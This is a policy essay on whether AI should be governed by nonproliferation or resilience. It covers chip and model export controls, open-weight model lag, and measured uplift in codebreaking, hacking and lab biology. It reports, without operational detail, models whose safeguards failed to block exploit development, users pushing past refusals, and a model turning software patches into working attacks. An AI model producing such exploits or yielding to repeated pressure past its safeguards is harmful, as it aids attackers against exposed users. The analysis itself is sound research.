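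On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time." Four days later he lifted all the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW, and also promised the government earlier access to future models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

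The controls lasted 18 days, which was too short to tell whether they kept anything from an adversary. But they showed that a government can cut off access to a hosted model worldwide within hours, which CoCom could not have done with milling machines.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order also raised the legal question of whether the department could require an export licence for Fable 5, which stayed on its servers and sent back text. The department had used a private letter that tells a company it now needs a licence. It sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that export chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Those products, unlike Fable 5, leave the country. The government avoided the question by withdrawing the order.

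Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Fable users never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

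The government's best argument is that a foreigner can extract much of a model's capability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to object code, the form in which customers receive ordinary programs, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is legally sound but perhaps weaker as policy, because distillation may transfer much more for less effort.

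### How good a choke point chips are

Leading American companies seem to train their models with much more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it calls that figure speculative. It estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. Yet Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months after GPT-5, scored almost as well on Epoch's index of general ability. A shortage of chips may therefore limit how large a model a company can train but not leave the company far behind.

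Chinese companies can get around such a shortage by renting chips abroad. A government could try to prevent this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that serves them. Because the licence would apply to the chips rather than the rental, the government would not have to settle whether using a distant computer is an export.

The best evidence against chips as a choke point is how closely open-weight models follow the frontier. To measure how far behind they are, a researcher takes an open model's score on a set of tests, finds the first closed model that scored as well, and counts the time between the two releases. The United States tests foreign models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. AISI does similar work in Britain, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. The latest is from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind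 Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measured by | Date | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models, general ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
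| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. The lag also depends on the type of task. On AISI's short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

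Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls have backfired, because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. AISI's figures fit this, since the lag it measured on hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Even a narrowing gap would not show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip supply is better supported. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, even though it was better than any chip they could get at home.

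Distillation is probably one way that Chinese laboratories have kept up despite having less computing power. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and its warnings do not establish how much distillation contributes.

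Hacking may be harder to learn through distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for help with cyberattacks, because a rival cannot train on answers it never gets. If so, the safeguards that stop criminals from using a closed model for attacks also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities.

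The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier improves at a rate *r* and open models are *L* months behind, the gap is roughly *r* × *L*, so doubling *r* doubles the gap. In the first months of 2026, the four-month lag Epoch reported corresponded to a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart.

The evidence suggests that chips are something of a choke point for training frontier models but a poor one for using them. Every nuclear bomb needs its own supply of fissile material, whereas a trained model can be copied without another training run. Chips are therefore more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, except that their product can be duplicated for free. Running a model takes some hardware, but not much by a government's standards. GLM-5.2, for example, fits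 in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips if its parameters are rounded to one byte each.

### Denial or resilience

The fullest case for the nuclear model is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track bomb material, and want chips to have built-in features that disable them if they are moved to an unauthorised location. They also want laboratories to protect their model weights from spies and block dangerous requests. These measures are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival states, they rely mainly on deterrence, and expect that a country that tried to race to dominance would have its data centres sabotaged.

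China's shortage of chips is therefore weak evidence about whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's nonproliferation plan would work. A terrorist group does not need to train a model if it can download one, and most of the best open models are Chinese. The plan depends on Beijing agreeing that some models are too dangerous to publish. Hendrycks and his coauthors think shared fear could lead to such an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. China has a way to enforce one, because companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But so far the process has not stopped companies from publishing models that will help with an attack. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the development of exploits.

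Derek Thompson reaches a similar conclusion, calling AI abnormal because of its unforeseen abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes him as saying that treating AI this way "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. But if AI's abilities are unpredictable, regulators don't know what to forbid either, so Thompson's argument supports testing each model before release more clearly than it supports any particular ban.

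Kapoor and Narayanan reply that "nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. They also expect the restrictions to grow, because a government serious about denying access to the technology would have to control open-weight releases, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would face the same choice again with the next technology.

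They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses normal rulemaking. They wrote before June 2026, but the order on Fable and Mythos had all three features, and, as they had feared, it extended to foreign staff. Anthropic objected mostly to the bypassing of normal rulemaking. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and open procedure.

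Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience instead. They point out that nobody restricted access to computers when worms began to spread across the internet. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and installed repairs faster. Programs that test software with odd inputs have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had closer access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, the essay recommends measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

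The weakness of this reply is that building resilience takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the American federal government is not known for handling well. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit group, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

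Delaying attackers' access to a new AI ability helps more when the delay is long relative to the time defenders need to prepare. If defenders need *D* months to protect a system and attackers get the ability *L* months after defenders do, the system is exposed for about *D* − *L* months. With a lag of six months, a software company that needs three months is never exposed, and a bank that needs twelve is exposed for six months instead of twelve. The delay makes little difference to a hospital that needs five years.

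The few months that nonproliferation can provide are valuable to defenders who move quickly, but schools, hospitals and power grids need the slower work that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They object only to treating the delay itself as the defence.

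Even defenders who fix flaws quickly can be exposed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The repairs were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users, so the attacks worked on the versions people were still running.

A delay also helps only if defenders have the better model during it. Project Glasswing followed this logic by giving Mythos 5 to defenders and keeping it from everyone else. An official justified the June order as a way to gain time for the government's own defences, but the order took the model away from the defenders who had it. The first American organisations got it back after two weeks, when GLM-5.2 had already been available to anyone in the world for ten days.

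## AI-assisted codebreaking, hacking and biology: how large the speedup is

The value of a few months' delay depends on how much a model would have helped an attacker during that time. The argument from speed also depends on how much AI helps, since nobody can show that AI has crossed a threshold without measuring its effect. Researchers have now measured that effect in several fields. Some recorded how much sooner people finished a task, and others recorded how many more people could do it at all, which they call uplift. The effects range from almost nothing to a factor of millions.

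### Codebreaking

A website proves its identity with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the American standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for more signature schemes that would resist quantum attacks. Researchers at Leiden University and another Dutch institute, Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, helped design one of the candidates, HAWK (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). By the summer of 2026, HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review.

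Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage fees. HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that mathematicians already knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One copy dropped the decisive idea as infeasible, and another made it work. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

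For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that work would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Because the method roughly halves the exponent, it saves far more on longer keys. Halving the exponent turns 2¹²⁸ steps into 2⁶⁴, while doubling a computer's speed only halves the time, whatever the key length.

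The size of the speedup is harder to estimate. Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but the reviewers had other schemes to study and did not work on HAWK around the clock. Anthropic also chose which results to lead with, and its post mentions gains of less than tenfold against several other algorithms. Still, someone without the relevant expertise found a flaw that the specialists had missed, and did so on a budget that a small company could afford.

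HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No deployed system used HAWK, and NIST's competition exists to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because cryptographers are still choosing the new standards.

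A large speedup can also have no practical effect. The version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that Anthropic studied, the most widely used cipher of its type, scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker would still need to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which nobody could do. The model came up with the method in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

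### How long a discovery stays exclusive

Outsiders can judge the HAWK attack because Anthropic published it, but they can't judge the discoveries that followed. On 2 December 2026, three American federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares this joint notice with one the NSA issued alone the same day. The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

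Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained three days later that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in a programmer's mistake. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but did not name any algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster an attack has become.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography that the weaknesses do not affect in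 the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The restriction is a form of nonproliferation, but it covers knowledge of a mathematical weakness, whereas the American export rules of the 1990s covered encryption programs, which somebody had to write before anyone could copy them. Anyone with a good enough model may find such a weakness, and two companies already have. The companies concede in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

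A result from October 2026 gives some idea of how long a discovery stays exclusive. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs a time that grows like 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its own, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

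If either company had kept the result to itself, the other would soon have found it anyway. But both have similar models and a lot of computing power, so their near-simultaneous success does not show how soon a weaker laboratory would have found it. The simpler proofs came after publication, when everyone knew that the hypothesis was false and could read why. Rivals got a much vaguer hint from the government's notice of 2 December, which revealed that there was something to find but not where to look.

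### Hacking

The most careful experiment on hacking used models that are now old. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for Britain's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of simulated attacks, half with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without AI. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

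Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also covers only people who finished, and AI may have affected who finished. The models helped novices most at the beginning of an attack, by giving them some basic skills or enough confidence to continue. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40 per cent of those who did had to follow up at least three times.

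AI companies now describe much more capable systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest hacking abilities. A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, which is a reason to check the warning against what attackers did next.

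Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

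In Japan, the daily rate of reported breaches by unauthorised access rose nearly eightfold between the spring and October 2026. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Officials and experts think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not separate those from the rest, and a single break-in at a shared supplier could produce many reports.

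Both sides of the dispute can cite the NCSC. It found old kinds of attack that old precautions would have stopped, which supports the continuity side. It also found a rise in the quantities that worry people who argue from speed, and the victims evidently had not taken those precautions.

Persistence can do a lot of damage without any novelty. If each attempt on a network succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

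1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in five attempts and about 64 per cent in fifty. An attacker who could afford five attempts can afford fifty if the cost of each falls tenfold. Real attempts are often not independent, though. If a company has fixed the flaw that a tool exploits, every attempt with that tool will fail, so ordinary precautions remain very useful.

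### Biology in the laboratory

Hacking can be done entirely at a computer, but growing a virus requires physical work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with that work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The mid-2025 models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and ran without safety classifiers.

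The tasks modelled the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

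The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which somebody working in secret would have to do.

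Models of the same generation helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, some of which took hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

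### What AI can do about tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory performance, and the trial gives this explanation some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Many also lacked the ability to tell good advice from bad, which experts acquire over years.

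The explanation fits growing cells less well. That task takes sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with it. But more than half of the people without AI succeeded. Far fewer assembled the right DNA, a task that starts with choosing pieces on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, 60 people had asked for materials for the DNA task, and the trial had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 of the 56 (21 per cent) made the right product, which seemed to show how hard the manual work was. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success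 rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent.

In many cases the models had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these errors and cope better with badly worded questions. SecureBio's scientists already held that lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier to misuse, as Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. The figure of 41 per cent is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. But the reanalysis makes the 2025 result an unreliable measure of what beginners could do now.

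Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models had improved mainly on difficult test questions, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. But a better test score does not establish that a beginner will succeed in a laboratory. A new trial with current models could establish this, but such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when most of the models they had tested were at least eight months old.

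Automation could reduce the need for manual skill more directly. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and handled some equipment failures. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. AutoDNA resembles Samuel Slater's cotton mill, which was hard to set up but easy to run. The person requesting an experiment needs less tacit knowledge because others have already supplied it. The people who run such laboratories can also refuse requests.

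Even a large uplift in laboratory skill might raise the danger by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how the risk of a human-caused outbreak would change if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They thought it would roughly double. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

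### AI research itself

If AI speeds up AI research, its speedups in other fields will arrive sooner. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

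Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI's help.

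Readers cannot check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company's index of its models' ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according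 to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two reports, or the index may not measure what Kavukcuoglu meant. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements rather than a remark in an interview, but it describes only one company at one time.

### Where the gains are largest

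The measurements do not share a unit, so it would be a mistake to rank them by size alone:

| What researchers measured | Change with AI | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to recover a small HAWK key | About 67 million times fewer | 2026 |
| Speed of the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES | 200 to 800 times faster | 2026 |
| Novices' accuracy on biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times higher | 2025 |
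| Time for successful novices to complete a hacking challenge | 2.2 times faster, not significant | 2025 |
| Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast | 2025–2026 |
| Novices' success at a typical laboratory task | About 1.4 times higher, not significant | 2025 |

Even so, the gains tend to be largest where a computer can check the work. A model looking for a weakness in a cipher can quickly test an idea, discard it and try another. In biology, a cell culture takes days to fail, and the person tending it may not learn why.

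The part of a job that AI cannot speed up soon sets the pace for the whole. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI does its share of a project 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 17 times faster when that share was 95 per cent of the work, but only about 25 per cent faster when it was 20 per cent. In the second case, an even better model would hardly help. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that faster coding can raise AI companies' output only up to a limit if their other work is a strict bottleneck.

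The hacking trial is an exception to this pattern. A computer can check whether a break-in has worked, yet the models of 2025 gave beginners little help with a complete attack. Checking lets a model learn from failed attempts, but the model must also be able to produce a promising approach, and its user has to let it try. The codebreaking results also come from newer models than the biology results, which exaggerates the contrast between the two fields. The fairest comparison is between the two biology studies, since both gave novices models from 2025. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but had a small and uncertain effect on their laboratory work.

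CAD/CAM software had a similarly uneven effect on engineering. It sped up the computer work, but engineers still had to cut the propeller, measure it and test it at sea, whereas a program that recovers a HAWK key needs no physical testing.

CAD/CAM users, such as the Soviet propeller designers, also had to come up with the central idea themselves, whereas the researcher who supervised the HAWK project did not have to know where to look for the flaw. In codebreaking, AI has therefore sped up the part of the job that CAD/CAM left to experts. In the laboratory, the models of 2025 were much more like CAD/CAM, because they helped with the plan but beginners still had to do the rest by hand.

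## Whether a large speedup can create a new kind of problem

The argument from speed depends on the speedup being uneven. The danger comes when discoveries are made faster but the people who have to deal with the results don't work any faster. If attacks, repairs, court cases and elections all happened ten times as fast, people would be busier, but no institution would fall behind the rest of society. AI's effects have been uneven so far, speeding up codebreaking far more than laboratory work.

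The worry that people can't adjust to new technology fast enough is older than AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and attempts to control the climate, asked, "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?" The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) raises the same question about AI in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. People have managed the adjustments so far, so anyone who expects them to fail now has to explain how much faster change would need to be for that to happen, and why.

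### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI that can do researchers' work would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

The argument for a large speedup compares growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends make it possible to run about 25 times as many copies of such a model each year. This growth is easy to overlook while AI does very little of the world's research. But if AI's contribution were one ten-thousandth of the human contribution and grew 25-fold a year, it would become the larger of the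 two within three years.

Ten times as many researchers would make progress less than ten times as fast, because discoveries get harder to find and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century's progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. To be safe, they raise the requirement to 10,000 times, since researchers also have to wait for experiments and equipment. In their cautious scenario, companies can no longer train larger models and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even then, once AI research effort matches human research effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

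Growth that steep may not last, and some of the extra effort may achieve nothing. In the best measurement so far, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is well short of tenfold, but people were still doing much of the work at the time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how a tenfold speedup would affect decisions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

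The same imbalance would arise if technology advanced at its actual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use the time better, but some delays come from rules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason for the delay may have been a requirement to give 15 days' public notice. An AI system could have read the trial data in minutes, but the notice period would still have been 15 days unless somebody changed the rule.

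### A simple model

Comparing the time defenders need with the time they have can also show when a speedup matters. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *S* years to spread to people who would misuse it, and society, starting at the same time, takes *A* years to adapt. People are exposed for *A* − *S* years, or not at all if *S* is larger.

| | Spread (*S*) | Adaptation (*A*) | Years of exposure |
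|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Spread 10 times faster, adaptation 2 times | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both 10 times faster | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 10 times faster, except for 2 years of adaptation that nothing can shorten | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

A tenfold speedup can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on what happens to adaptation. If spread becomes *s* times faster and adaptation *a* times faster, people are exposed when

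*s* / *a* > *S* / *A*

With these numbers, *S*/*A* is 1.5. Society can cope with repeated accelerations as long as spread gains no more than 50% on adaptation overall, but it can start to fail after a small gain beyond that.

The two years that nothing can shorten set a stricter limit. Even if everything else speeds up equally, people become exposed once the speedup exceeds a factor of 3.5. Once spread is more than 7.5 times faster, it takes less than two years, so people are exposed even if society does everything else instantly.

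The model also treats one capability at a time, so it can overstate how well institutions keep up. An agency that can deal with ten new dangers a year has no lasting backlog if nine arrive each year. But if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two every year, and the agency takes longer to reach each new danger.

### Who sets the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that *S* would shrink much. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they apply their argument about deployment even to a future where AI methods improve at unlimited speed. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

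They have evidence beyond the history of electrification. They and their colleagues reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution about newer methods is often justified. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

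The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users even though the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot immediately, without asking anyone. The essay cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and the companies already use their own newest models with little regulation to slow them.

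Those surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that people may use it very little. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Narayanan and Kapoor probably have the stronger argument about the economy, because a firm has to change how it works before AI makes much difference to its output. Their objection is weaker for misuse, which may take only a single session.

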